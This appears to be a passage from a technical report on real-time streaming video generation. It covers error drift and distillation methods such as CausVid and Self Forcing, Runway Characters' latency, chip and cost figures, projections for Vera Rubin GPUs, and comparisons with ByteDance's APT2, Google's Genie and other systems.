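| Grows by 1 percent per frame | 1.01 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 50 |
| Stays the same | 1.00 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Shrinks by 10 percent per frame | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model makes equally good individual frames in all three rows, but in the top row the picture is ruined within half a minute. In the bottom row the video never gets noticeably worse, because the error settles at δ/(1 − a), or 1 unit.

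Teacher forcing gives the model no practice at correcting errors, because the history in training is always clean. It may even teach the model to preserve them. In a real video, a face that was slightly red a moment ago is almost certainly still slightly red, so the model learns to copy colours from frame to frame, which pushes a towards 1. On-policy training puts frames with the model's own errors into the history, then applies a correction from a teacher model that has learned what normal faces look like. The student can learn to bring the colour back a little each time, which lowers a below 1 even if δ stays the same. Runway notes that a language model can correct itself in the text that follows, whereas a video model builds each frame directly on the flawed ones before it.

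The table also shows a weakness of training on short clips. After five seconds, the accumulated error is 3.5 if errors grow by 1 percent per frame and 3.0 if they stay constant, a difference that training could easily miss. After 30 seconds, the totals are 50 and 18. For the model to learn to avoid slow error growth, it has to generate sequences during training that are long enough for the growth to show.

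But Runway found that it could not begin with long sequences. Early in training, the student drifts so badly that by the end of a long sequence its video barely resembles anything the teacher would produce. The teacher's corrections then push toward a result unconnected to the frames the student has already generated, and training becomes unstable. Runway therefore starts with short sequences and lengthens them as the student improves, and reports that this works better than a fixed length. By the time the student has to generate the later frames, its errors in the earlier ones are small enough for the teacher's corrections to be useful. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026), a report on an interactive world model, also describes a similar curriculum.

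*LongForcing* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, measures the effect of training sequence length, which Runway's post does not report. The researchers trained text-to-video models on self-generated sequences of about 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds. The average drift score at the 59th second fell from 67.5 for the model trained on 5-second sequences to 31.9 for the one trained on 20-second sequences. Human judges preferred videos from the 20-second model in 72 percent of comparisons and videos from the 5-second model in 16 percent, with the rest tied.

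The benefit did not increase steadily with training length, however. On an automatic quality test of 30-second videos, the four models scored 81.9, 78.0, 79.2 and 82.8, so doubling the training length to 10 seconds made the result worse. Each length had a separately trained teacher, and a weaker teacher may explain part of the dip. After preparing the student on short clips, the Alibaba and Tsinghua team also used a fixed length throughout the on-policy stage and still got good results at 20 seconds. Increasing the length gradually may therefore help without being necessary, at least up to 20 seconds.

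### CausVid and Self Forcing

The method builds mainly on two earlier ones. One is CausVid, the streaming model with the 1.3-second initial delay, which Yin and colleagues from MIT and Adobe presented at the CVPR conference in 2025. Its central idea was to pair a causal student model, which uses only earlier frames, with a teacher model that uses both earlier and later frames.

The researchers first tried making the teacher causal too, but its drift carried over into the student. Distribution matching was also unstable when it began with an untrained causal student. To prepare the student, they had the teacher generate 1,000 videos and recorded each path from noise to picture. The student learned to jump from a few points on each path straight to the finished video. They then ran 6,000 rounds of distribution matching. The whole process took about two days on 64 H100 chips, much less computing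 than it takes to train a large video model from scratch.

Yin and colleagues left parts out to test what each one contributed. The scores below come from VBench, an automatic benchmark for generated videos, where higher is better.

| Model | Network passes | Motion and consistency | Picture quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clip model | 100 | 94.6 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Causal model, not distilled | 100 | 92.4 | 60.1 | 28.5 |
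| Preparation on recorded paths only | 4 | 92.9 | 48.1 | 25.3 |
| Distribution matching without preparation | 4 | 93.4 | 60.6 | 29.4 |
| Both, with a causal teacher | 4 | 91.9 | 61.7 | 28.2 |
| Both, with the clip model as teacher | 4 | 94.7 | 64.4 | 30.1 |

A student trained only to copy the teacher's paths is fast but produces poor pictures, and most of the quality comes from distribution matching. Trained with both methods, the student scores higher than its teacher on all three measures, but Yin and colleagues report that its videos flicker more and are less varied. The tests used ten-second videos, the same length as the training clips, so they are weak evidence of how the model performs on long streams.

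CausVid trained its student on real videos with a different amount of noise in each block, a technique called diffusion forcing. The student therefore never trained on its own output. Yin and colleagues still thought that using a two-way teacher had largely prevented drift, because picture quality stayed roughly constant in 30-second tests.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Self Forcing* that the videos CausVid generated during training did not come from the distribution it would produce in use, so its loss matched the wrong distribution. This is an example of exposure bias, which arises when a model trains on perfect histories but must then rely on histories it generated itself. They instead ran the student during training just as in use, with its KV cache, and evaluated the complete video at the end. Runway's on-policy stage follows the same principle, while its off-policy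 stage resembles CausVid and provides a starting point that takes little compute.

Generating whole videos inside the training loop takes a lot of computation. Huang, Li and colleagues made it practical by using a student model with few denoising steps and calculating the gradient through only one of them, chosen at random. They also did not carry gradients back through the cache into earlier frames. The student therefore learns to generate the best frames it can from a flawed history, but receives no direct signal about which of its earlier outputs caused the flaws. With these shortcuts, their method reached better quality than the parallel alternatives in the same training time. The finished model generated 17 frames per second on one H100 chip, with a delay of less than a second.

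*Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists VBench results for versions of CausVid and Self Forcing with the same size of student and the same teacher, which gives an idea of how much the on-policy stage, where the model trains on its own output, adds. On five-second videos, Self Forcing scored 84.3 overall and CausVid 81.3, mostly because Self Forcing followed the prompt better. On 30-second videos, picture quality dropped between the first and last five seconds by 2.2 points for Self Forcing and 2.7 for CausVid, so the on-policy stage removed only about a fifth of the drift.

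Causal Forcing, a 2026 method, also changed how the student is prepared, replacing CausVid's two-way teacher in that stage with a causal one trained by teacher forcing. According to *LiveAnimate* (2026), the reason is that the original approach violates "frame-level ODE injectivity". In a two-way teacher, the finished version of a frame depends partly on the noise in later frames, which a causal student can't see. The same visible input can therefore have several correct answers, and a student trained with squared error will learn to produce their blurry average. The two-way teacher remains in the distribution matching stage, where the student doesn't have to reproduce individual videos.

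By the middle of 2026, converting a clip model into a streaming model had become a standard procedure. *Causal-rCM* (2026) combines teacher forcing and self forcing in an open recipe. Runway's version differs mainly in scale and in what it leaves out. The September post mentions no preparation on recorded paths, and neither it nor the Solaris paper gives the exact number of denoising steps, although Agarwal and colleagues report four for Runway Characters. A competitor with a good clip model and enough computing power could attempt the same conversion without knowing any of Runway's secrets.

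### What remains unsolved about drift

Models trained by these methods still deteriorate when they generate videos much longer than their training sequences. Gao and colleagues tested Self Forcing on increasingly long videos. A version that generates one latent frame at a time dropped from a VBench score of 79.1 at 10 seconds to 70.9 at 60 seconds, while a version that generates three latent frames together scored 77.4 at 60 seconds. This is a problem for responsive characters, because smaller blocks of frames allow faster reactions but give errors more opportunities to pass from one block to the next.

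Gao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the teacher, which evaluates the whole video at once and favours consistency over time. If the background has already turned green, a sudden return to natural colours would look like an error, so the teacher's estimate keeps some of the green. In the earlier example, the teacher itself pushes *a* back towards 1 when the history is bad enough. In *LongForcing*'s mathematical analysis, the guarantee that a student will recover from a degraded state similarly depends on how often the teacher would recover from the same state.

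Gao and colleagues' solution is to have the teacher evaluate each block alone, without access to the history. The student still generates from its own flawed earlier output, but the teacher always corrects it toward a clean picture. The visual quality score stayed almost level, at 84.7 after 10 seconds and 84.5 after 60, even though the model had trained only on five-second sequences. Because the blocks were evaluated separately, they did not join smoothly and the video flickered. A second round of training with the usual whole-video teacher fixed most of this. The result suggests that much of the seemingly unavoidable quality loss in streaming comes from how these models are trained.

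Wang and colleagues note that colour shifts and blurring appear even in models that train entirely on their own output, so exposure bias can't be the only cause of drift. They suspect that the form in which the model receives past frames also contributes. The model refines each block over several denoising steps, but normally uses only the finished version to generate the next block. In their method, the early denoising steps of a new block use a rougher version of the previous blocks, and later steps use a more refined one. This reduced the loss of picture quality over 30 seconds from 2.2 points to 1.4.

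Two competing methods in the same test, both specially trained on long videos, lost only about 0.6 points but scored lower overall. Their image quality was about as good, but they did worse on a group of measures that includes the amount of movement. A video with little movement has few chances to go wrong, so a low drift score can be misleading unless the test also measures motion.

Attention sinks also help, but only partly. *FreqForcing* (2026) reports that a sink slows the build-up of error inside the network while visual quality continues to fall. The cache imposes another limit, since a model can't correct its work against frames it has discarded. *ABot-World-0* gives this as a reason drift persists even after training on self-generated sequences. It adds that attention over the full history of a long session would take too much computation.

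*Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) distinguishes between visual errors that accumulate and earlier content that the model forgets. The two problems need different remedies. Better training can teach a model what skin generally looks like, so that it can restore natural skin colour, but not what was written on a particular mug two minutes ago. For a talking character with a fixed reference picture, the face is the easiest thing to preserve. Problems are more likely with details that first appeared during the call, such as a scar or a ring that the picture didn't show.

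It is hard to judge from published examples how long current systems can run. The *LongForcing* team shows pictures from sessions of up to 24 hours, and Gao and colleagues show one 500-second video, but these are selected illustrations. Their systematic tests end at about one minute. Alaluf and colleagues list coherence in long, open-ended sessions among the unsolved problems of Solaris, which was one of Runway's newest models in September.

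Runway is more confident about its talking characters, and its GWM-1 page promises extended conversations "without quality degradation". Agarwal and colleagues ran ten-minute sessions with Runway Characters to check whether compressing the KV cache made lip movements less accurate. They found no such effect in four sessions for each version. However, the comparison would not have revealed drift that affected both versions equally, and a lip-sync score can stay high while the face slowly turns into someone else's. Agarwal and colleagues also found that two runs of the same system, given identical inputs, differed after ten seconds as much as any two versions did, because tiny numerical differences had made the videos diverge. Both videos may be good, so a test of drift has to measure whether the person on screen still looks like the original picture, rather than compare a long stream with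 a reference recording pixel by pixel.

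## Engineering measurements of speed and computing cost

Runway has published far better measurements for Runway Characters than for the model it demonstrated in March. Characters follows speech instead of typed prompts and mainly animates a head and face, but like the rest of Runway's GWM-1 family, it is a streaming model made from Gen-4.5. It is therefore the best available guide to how much computing the March demonstration needed. Runway produced all the figures, though the later ones come with repeated runs, data from paying customers' sessions and an account of what went wrong.

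### Speed per picture and speed of response

*Building Runway Characters* (Runway, May 2026) describes how the product keeps up with playback. The model generates one latent frame, or four video frames, at a time, so it has 167 milliseconds for each step. Diffusion took 151 milliseconds and decoding took 119, so running them one after the other would have taken 270 milliseconds, well over the limit.

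Runway's solution was to give the decoder its own hardware. While the decoder works on one group of pictures, the diffusion model is already making the next. If D is the diffusion time and V the decoding time, then

time between groups ≈ max(D, V) = 151 ms

time to the first group = D + V = 270 ms

Runway's figure of about 37 milliseconds per frame comes from dividing 151 milliseconds by four frames. It measures throughput and is within the frame budget of 42 milliseconds.

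In conversation, most of the delay comes before the video model starts generating. In the session Runway described, the voice agent (the software that recognises speech and produces a spoken reply) took 1,185 milliseconds and the video system took 567, for a total of 1.75 seconds at the server. The network round trip could add another 400 milliseconds. In November Agarwal and colleagues measured the delay up to the moment the character's voice reached the user's browser. Over 43 turns, the median was 2.13 seconds, almost exactly the May figure of 1.75 seconds plus the network delay, and one turn in ten took 3 seconds or more.

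The video system accounted for about half a second of the November delay. Waiting for the previous step and denoising together took 289 milliseconds, decoding took 117, handing over the result took 14, and a buffer that smooths playback added 74. Because the system also has three to five groups of pictures in progress at any time, the character keeps talking for a median of 0.78 seconds after the voice agent signals that the user has interrupted.

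### How much arithmetic one character needs

The model behind Characters has about 57 billion parameters, or weights. Each weight takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every patch of the latent frame. A latent frame has 757 patches and goes through the network four times, once for each denoising step. The matrix multiplications therefore need about

2 × 57 billion × 757 × 4 ≈ 345 trillion operations

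for every four pictures. Agarwal and colleagues give 343 trillion, plus 30 trillion for attention. At six latent frames per second, this comes to 2.24 quadrillion operations per second, or 2.24 PFLOP/s, for as long as the conversation lasts.

A single H100 chip can't generate this HD video in real time. Its theoretical peak is 1.98 PFLOP/s with eight-bit (FP8) numbers, and real programs run well below that. Runway splits every layer of the network across three H100s, which compute their parts at the same time. A fourth handles decoding and incoming audio. Giving each chip different layers or denoising steps and passing frames from one chip to the next would have kept the chips busy, but each frame would have had to go through all of them before anyone saw it.

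### From eight chips to four

Characters launched on eight H100s per conversation. Runway later moved it to four B200s, the next generation of NVIDIA chips, and then rewrote enough of the software to run it on four H100s. When Agarwal and colleagues tested the launch software on four H100s, diffusion took 240.9 milliseconds per step and the system ran at only 16.4 frames per second. The fully optimised version took 147.4 milliseconds per step and sustained 26.4 frames per second.

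Most of the improvement came from changes to the KV cache, where the model stores its working data on earlier frames. The network has 60 layers and makes four passes per latent frame, so it accesses a cache 240 times per latent frame. Only 757 of the 5,788 entries in each cache are new, but the launch software reprocessed every entry each time, which took 70 of the 239 milliseconds that the chips were busy.

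The model marks when a frame occurred by rotating its stored keys through an angle. The launch software rotated every key again each time the model consulted them, while the new version rotates each key once, when it stores it. The angles have to stay within a fixed range, so every 42 steps the new version turns all the keys in the window back by the same amount. That step takes 245 milliseconds instead of 147, but a small reserve of finished video normally hides the delay.

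The launch software also converted the entire cache to FP8 every time it read the cache, whereas the new version converts only the new entries. The new version also overwrites the oldest frame in place instead of shifting the whole window to make room for a new one. In a test that added the optimisations one by one, these three changes to the cache accounted for 66.7 of the first 76.7 milliseconds saved.

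Smaller savings came from avoiding other repeated work. The four denoising steps always use the same noise levels, so the system can calculate the settings for those levels once and reuse them. This reduced one component's running time from 11.8 milliseconds to 0.8. Runway also merged several short operations that precede attention, so the chip writes intermediate results to memory and reads them back less often.

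The last big improvement concerns communication between chips. Each of the three chips computes only part of a layer's output, so they have to add their results before the next layer can start. The old software waited for the whole multiplication to finish before sending anything. The new program sends completed pieces while the chip computes the rest, and the switch connecting the chips adds them. This cut the time for one multiplication and its addition from 208 to 154 microseconds. Over 240 repetitions, that should save about 13 milliseconds per step, and the measured saving was 12. Runway had to take the program out of service after a software upgrade caused machines to run out of memory, a problem that its tests with fixed prompts had missed. It switched the program back on in October.

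The May system needed more or faster chips than the November system for a similar step time, 151 milliseconds in May and 147 in November. Runway didn't name the chips in its May post. *The infrastructure behind Runway Characters*, an account of the product by the venture-capital firm Amplify Partners, describes four GPUs for diffusion and separate hardware for the decoder.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested other arrangements:

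| Chips for one conversation | Time per four pictures | Maximum frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Four H100s, launch software | 242.8 ms | 16.5 |
| Four H100s, fully optimised | 149.1 ms | 26.8 |
| Eight H100s, optimised, with a faster decoder | 109.0 ms | 37 |
| Three B200s, optimised | 142.9 ms | 28 |
| Four B200s, optimised | 107.4 ms | 37 |
| Eight B200s, optimised, with an FP8 decoder | 65.5 ms | 61 |

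Doubling the number of H100s makes the system only 1.4 times faster, because the chips spend more time exchanging results and the single decoding chip limits the speed. A rack of 72 chips won't generate one person's video 18 times faster than four chips would.

These are benchmark results, but Characters was also fast in ordinary use. Over seven weeks from mid-August, 99.5 percent of sessions that streamed for at least a second averaged more than 23.5 frames per second. No comparable record exists for the March model.

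### Why a second user nearly doubles the work

Chatbot companies save money by serving many people on the same chip at once. A language model usually generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for each user, and the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can apply that weight to dozens of users' tokens in little extra time.

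A video model applies each weight to hundreds of patches at once, even for a single viewer. In Characters, the matrix multiplications already run at about two-thirds of the chip's FP8 peak, which leaves little spare capacity. A second viewer would add another 757 patches, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the step would then take nearly twice as long. The step already takes 147 milliseconds and the limit is 167, so both conversations would stall. Runway therefore gives each conversation its own group of chips.

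### What Vera Rubin's specifications imply

In its January announcement, Runway quoted 50 PFLOP/s of "inference compute" for each Rubin GPU. Set beside the H100's 1.98, this suggests a 25-fold improvement. But the two numbers describe different kinds of arithmetic, as NVIDIA's specifications show:

| Number format | One Rubin GPU | Full rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 (four bits), sparse | 50 PFLOP/s | 3,600 PFLOP/s |
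| NVFP4 (four bits), dense | 35 PFLOP/s | 2,520 PFLOP/s |
| FP8 (eight bits), dense | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 1,260 PFLOP/s |
| BF16 (sixteen bits), dense | 4 PFLOP/s | 288 PFLOP/s |

A sparse speed figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip can skip, while a dense figure counts only the work it performs. Characters uses dense FP8 arithmetic for its main calculations. In dense FP8, a Rubin GPU has 8.8 times the peak speed of an H100 (17.5 ÷ 1.98), about a third of the headline improvement.

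Runway could switch to four-bit numbers, but this might alter the video. Agarwal and colleagues tried them on B200s and found that the video differed from the normal output by a larger amount than two runs of the same system differ from each other. They treated the result as a limit on possible speed and did not recommend it for use.

The peak also overstates what a program can achieve. On H100s, the optimised diffusion model reached 43 percent of the FP8 peak. The rest was lost to communication, conversions between number formats, attention and multiplications that ran below full speed. Dividing the rack's 1,260 PFLOP/s by the 2.24 PFLOP/s that one conversation needs would give 562 simultaneous conversations, which is far too high an estimate.

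A more careful estimate starts with the time the H100s spend on each group of four frames. Diffusion occupies three chips for 147 milliseconds, or 442 chip-milliseconds, and decoding takes 114 milliseconds on the fourth chip. If Rubin delivers its full 8.8-fold advantage, diffusion would take 50 chip-milliseconds. Decoding probably uses sixteen-bit numbers, for which a Rubin GPU is only about four times as fast as an H100, so it would take 28. The total is 78 of the 167 milliseconds available on one GPU for each group, so one Rubin GPU could serve two people and a full rack about 150.

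The move from H100 to B200 suggests this estimate is still too high. Basic FP8 matrix multiplication ran 1.9 times faster on the newer chip, but the chip time for a whole diffusion step fell only by a factor of about 1.6. If Rubin achieved half of its theoretical advantage, each GPU would serve one viewer and the rack would serve 72. About 70 to 150 viewers per rack seems reasonable for a model like Characters, though nobody has published a measurement.

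Processing several viewers' videos together on a Rubin GPU would still save little time. Reading all 57 gigabytes of weights four times would take about 12 milliseconds at the GPU's full memory speed of 19.2 terabytes per second, while the arithmetic for one viewer would take at least 21 milliseconds. Two viewers could share some of the reading, but the arithmetic, which takes longer, would double.

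For the same reason, the large savings advertised for language models don't carry over to video. NVIDIA promises that its new system will generate text at a tenth of the previous generation's cost per token. Its comparison uses a language model with long inputs, and the system can spread much of the expense over many users. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reports that a customer measured up to 4.8 times the token throughput of the older GB200 rack, also with a language model.

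### Could the first frame appear in 100 milliseconds?

Characters, as Runway described it in May, could not have matched the time to first frame that New Atlas reported for the March model. Its first group of frames has no earlier group to overlap with, so it needs the full 151 milliseconds for diffusion and then 119 for decoding, a total of 270 milliseconds. If the March model was similar, it must have run on faster chips, done less work for its first frame, or both. This is an inference, since Runway has not disclosed the March model's size or number of denoising steps.

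Using more of the older H100 chips would not have been enough. On eight H100s, with the best versions of the software, diffusion took 98.9 milliseconds and decoding took 96, or 195 in total. Eight B200s come much closer, finishing a new group every 65.5 milliseconds. Neither stage can take longer than that, so the first group would arrive within 131 milliseconds.

Rubin GPUs could plausibly close the remaining gap. By the estimate above, a single GPU would need 78 milliseconds for the first group if it achieved its full advantage over the H100, and 156 milliseconds if it achieved half. Splitting the diffusion work among several GPUs would shorten the delay further. The demonstration may therefore have used only a small part of the rack.

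Runway could also have made the first step smaller. In Wan, the first latent frame represents one picture instead of four. If the March model worked the same way, decoding its first picture might take about a quarter of the usual time. Halving the number of denoising steps for that frame would roughly halve the diffusion time. With the May figures, the two changes together give

151 ÷ 2 + 119 ÷ 4 ≈ 105 milliseconds

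without any new hardware. The first picture might look a little rougher, but the model could return to its usual number of steps for the next frame. A smaller model or a lower resolution would help too. The reported speed is therefore believable, but it does not reveal how much of the credit belongs to NVIDIA's chips.

Characters' start-up time suggests that the March model was already loaded and prepared when the user entered a prompt. Even with the model already in memory, a new Characters session outputs its first frames 5.4 to 9.9 seconds after a machine starts processing it, because the system must process the reference image and then run the first six steps slowly while the cache fills. If every prompt in March began a new video, Runway must have found a much faster way to start one. Continuing a running video with a new instruction would avoid most of the start-up work.

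The figure probably also leaves out delivery over the internet. Sending the finished video of Characters to a browser takes about 190 milliseconds, nearly twice the total time reported in March. Even if a visitor near the computer saw a picture within 100 milliseconds, a customer using Runway's current delivery system would wait longer.

### What the one-day port shows

Runway took one day to port Gen-4.5 to NVIDIA's Rubin chips, that is, to get it running correctly on them. This shows that Rubin chips can run software written for older ones, so a company with a large codebase can start using the new machines without first rewriting its models. The quick port also suggests that NVIDIA's basic software for Rubin was working by January.

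Software that runs on a new chip may not run efficiently, as Runway found when it moved Characters from H100s to B200s. Storing the cache in FP8 saved 17 milliseconds per step on H100s. On B200s it added between 2.4 and 6.7 milliseconds, because the available attention program could not read the cache in Runway's format and the system had to convert it back each time. The program that combines multiplication with communication also needed a new version built around the B200's own instructions. During development, that version sometimes froze while the chip appeared to be at full load.

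A faster chip would shorten the wait for a clip but would not make Gen-4.5 a streaming model. If a clip takes a minute on H100s, the same number of Rubin GPUs would still need about 7 seconds before any video appeared, even at their full 8.8-fold advantage.

### The cost of one viewer

The hardware cost of a conversation depends on the number of chips, their rent and how much of the time they are in use:

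cost per viewer-hour = chips per viewer × hourly rent per chip ÷ share of time in use

GPU rental prices vary widely. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which updates every five minutes, has listed B200s from $3.06 an hour. Three of them can run Characters, so at that price a conversation would cost $9.18 an hour, or about 15 cents a minute. Four H100s at an assumed $2.50 each would cost $10 an hour. The cheapest H100s rent for much less, but they include machines that are unsuitable for live calls because the owner can take them back at short notice.

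Idle time can double these amounts. A new machine takes a median of 6.5 minutes to load and prepare the model, so Runway has to keep spare machines running instead of starting one when a customer arrives. If four H100s are in use half the time, they cost $20 per hour of conversation. That figure excludes the voice agent and the network, but a large customer like Runway probably pays less than the advertised rent.

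Vera Rubin could lower the cost per viewer if Runway shared the rack among many people. A Rubin GPU that served one viewer would be cheaper than four H100s if it rented for less than $10 an hour, and one that served two would be cheaper per viewer below $20. Giving one person the whole rack of 72 GPUs would cost $310 an hour even at $4.31 per GPU-hour, GPUTable's lowest price for the older GB300.

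### When customers could use Vera Rubin

Runway had access to Vera Rubin long before most other companies. At the opening of GTC, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the chips were in full production but that partners would not offer systems until the second half of the year. *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that cloud companies were receiving racks by mid-June. In late July, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle.

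A cloud company may have a rack running before customers can rent it. Patrizio reports that CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin customer, the software company Cognition, started its cluster in early September, nearly six months after GTC. Wider access came towards the end of the year. In October, ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that Google would open its systems to customers in Europe in November. Buck (2026) announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that Amazon had made its own systems generally available on 1 December.

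Developers who wanted a live talking character could already use Runway's Characters. Modal (2026), a company that rents out cloud computing, reported in March that Runway had used its service to take Characters from proof of concept to production in under 30 days. The expensive chips were in a data centre, so anyone with access to Runway's interface could use Characters from an ordinary computer.

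## Other real-time video systems and independent comparisons

ByteDance and Google had both announced real-time 720p video generation systems running at 24 frames per second by August 2025, before Runway's GWM-1 matched those figures in December. The time to first frame reported for Runway's March 2026 demonstration improved on the 170-millisecond delay that ByteDance had already published for 720p video.

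### Real-time systems before March 2026

ByteDance's Seaweed APT appeared in January 2025. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model generated a two-second 720p video in real time on eight H100 chips, with a single denoising step. But it generated the clip as a whole, so the user waited up to two seconds to see it, and the video ended after 49 frames.

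Its successor, APT2, is a streaming model with 8 billion parameters that makes one latent frame (four video frames) at a time. In June 2025 it ran at 24.8 frames per second on one H100 at 736 by 416 pixels, and at 24.2 on eight H100s at 1,280 by 720. Lin and colleagues give delays of 0.16 and 0.17 seconds, which is the time needed to make four frames at those speeds (4 ÷ 24.2 ≈ 0.165). A command that arrives while the model is making the previous group waits about 0.08 seconds longer on average, so the total delay is roughly a quarter of a second. In the same comparison, MAGI-1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, had a delay of seven seconds on eight H100s at 736 by 416.

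Nine months before GTC, ByteDance also published a version of APT2 that animates a person from a still picture. For every frame, the model receives a human pose, which software can extract from a video of someone else. Its average pose error was 2.74, worse than the 2.14 of OmniHuman-1, a slower model, but better than four other systems. With a camera supplying the poses, an operator could control an invented person's whole body by moving their own. This would be closer to a live deepfake than a figure that follows typed instructions is.

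*StreamDiT*, by Kodaira, Hou and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, streams video without making the model fully causal. It keeps 16 latent frames in a moving buffer, arranged in eight pairs that range from nearly clean (the oldest) to pure noise (the newest). Each pass through the network removes some noise from every pair. The oldest pair then leaves the buffer as eight finished video frames, and a new pair of noise enters. A pass takes 482 milliseconds on one H100, so the system generates about 16 frames per second at 512 by 512 pixels.

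StreamDiT accepts new prompts during a video. In one example, a calm lake in daylight turns into a moonlit lake and then into a fireworks display. Each frame spends eight passes, or about 3.9 seconds, in the buffer. When the prompt changes, the frames about to leave the buffer have already taken shape under the old prompt, so the new one probably needs several seconds to take full effect, even though new frames appear every half second.

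Google's Genie 3 is a world model, which generates a scene that a user can move through. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported 720p video at 24 frames per second that stayed largely consistent for several minutes. Typed instructions could change the weather or add objects and characters. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Keynote #9 Genie 3* calls it the first foundation world model with real-time interaction at that resolution and frame rate. Google did not publish a response time in milliseconds or the hardware it used.

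At first only a small group of academics and creators could try Genie 3. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced on 29 January that American subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it through a web app. TechSpot reported that the app had noticeable input lag and fixed-length sessions, and did not yet let users edit a running scene. Editing a running scene is the feature most like Runway's demonstration.

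World Labs released a public browser demonstration of *RTFM* (2025) in October. The model runs on one H100 and stores each generated frame with its position and viewing direction. When a user returns to a place, the model retrieves the frames made nearby, so it can retain a large scene without processing the entire history. RTFM could show a room from any angle but was not designed to show a person acting in it, and World Labs listed moving worlds as future work. The company gave no resolution, frame rate or delay.

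### One-step generation by adversarial training

APT2 is fast largely because it uses a single denoising step. ByteDance relies mainly on adversarial training, whereas Runway uses distribution matching. In adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real video from generated video, while the generator learns to produce video that the discriminator classifies as real.

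Let D be the discriminator's score for a frame, with higher scores for frames that look more real, and let Δ = D(generated) − D(real). Apart from some extra terms that stabilise training, the two networks try to reduce

L_generator = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

L_discriminator = log(1 + e^Δ)

The generator's loss falls when its frames score higher than real ones, and the discriminator's loss falls when those frames score lower. This discourages the blur that normally comes with generating in a single step, because real frames are sharp and the discriminator can easily reject blurry ones.

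ByteDance first retrains its clip model to generate frames in order. It then distills the model into a one-step generator, whose pictures are still blurry, and finishes with adversarial training on the generator's own output. The process took about a week on 256 H100s, or about 43,000 chip-hours, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller CausVid.

The discriminator doesn't need a correct continuation to compare with the generated one, so ByteDance could train on generated videos longer than its source material. The average shot in most training sets lasts eight seconds. APT2 generated sequences of nearly a minute, and the discriminator evaluated them in overlapping segments of about ten seconds. On one-minute videos, the resulting model scored 62.2 for frame quality, compared with 57.9 for a model trained on ten-second sequences. A version trained on 20-second sequences scored higher for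 frame quality, at 65.7, but its score for motion and consistency was 85.6, compared with 89.8 for the final model.

Evaluating segments separately is a serious drawback when the goal is to imitate a person. The discriminator never compares the first segment with the last, so it cannot penalise a face that gradually becomes someone else's. Lin and colleagues report that the model has difficulty keeping subjects and scenes consistent. Defects can also persist for a long time, because the discriminator penalises sudden changes, including the disappearance of a defect. In the team's tests, the model could generate five-minute videos, but they contained visible artifacts.

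Distillation methods have since come close to the same number of steps. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), a report on generated game worlds, uses one called Causal Forcing++ that generates individual frames in one or two steps.

### Systems from later in 2026

Runway introduced GWM Worlds 2 in September. The user first describes the scene, its characters and its physical rules, then sends text actions, such as a sword stroke, a spoken reply or a flood, to any character or to the scene itself. Sessions have no preset length, but the model keeps only recent frames in its cache. Runway acknowledges that long-term memory is imperfect and that fast camera turns can damage details and textures.

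Runway also concedes that typing actions during live play "would be too slow". Its demonstration uses keys and mouse buttons to trigger prewritten prompts. For some of the published videos, the team wrote all the actions in advance, which currently gives better results because the text can describe more of the scene. A person typing 40 words a minute needs 15 seconds for a ten-word instruction. In a live conversation, that delay would matter far more than whether the first frame took 100 or 170 milliseconds.

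Google announced Genie 4 on 28 October. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes and generates sound, including dialogue that adapts to events. Users can add people to a running scene by typing prompts, and a separate Gemini model breaks complicated requests into steps and checks whether the video follows them. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. The next day, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (Google, 2026) announced developer access at 720p. Paying customers could therefore change a running HD video by typing, while Runway had still not released its March model.

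The published durations for Genie are hard to compare. Gangwar describes two minutes as double Genie 3's limit, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter had claimed that Genie 3 stayed consistent for several minutes and had a visual memory of up to one minute. According to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026), Genie 3 gained three-minute sessions in November. A model can fail to reproduce a room that has gone out of view while the visible picture remains good, and a company can end a session before either the memory or the picture fails.

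Some research models now respond in well under 100 milliseconds on chips older than Rubin. Song and colleagues' PixVid, which responds in 34 milliseconds, runs at 864 by 480 pixels on one B200. Its average rotation error when following a requested camera path was 5.4 degrees, compared with 4.2 for the slower model it was tested against. Chou and colleagues generated each frame in 36 milliseconds with a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one B200, and in 45 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter model on a multi-GPU machine.

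Their gains came partly from changes outside the denoising steps. Chou and colleagues found that decoding and cache updates accounted for more than half the delay in leading models, and they replaced both with lighter methods. *Streaming-AAA* (2026), a report on game video, describes a system that reduces the overhead of cache updates by writing the previous frame into the cache during the same network pass that begins denoising the next one.

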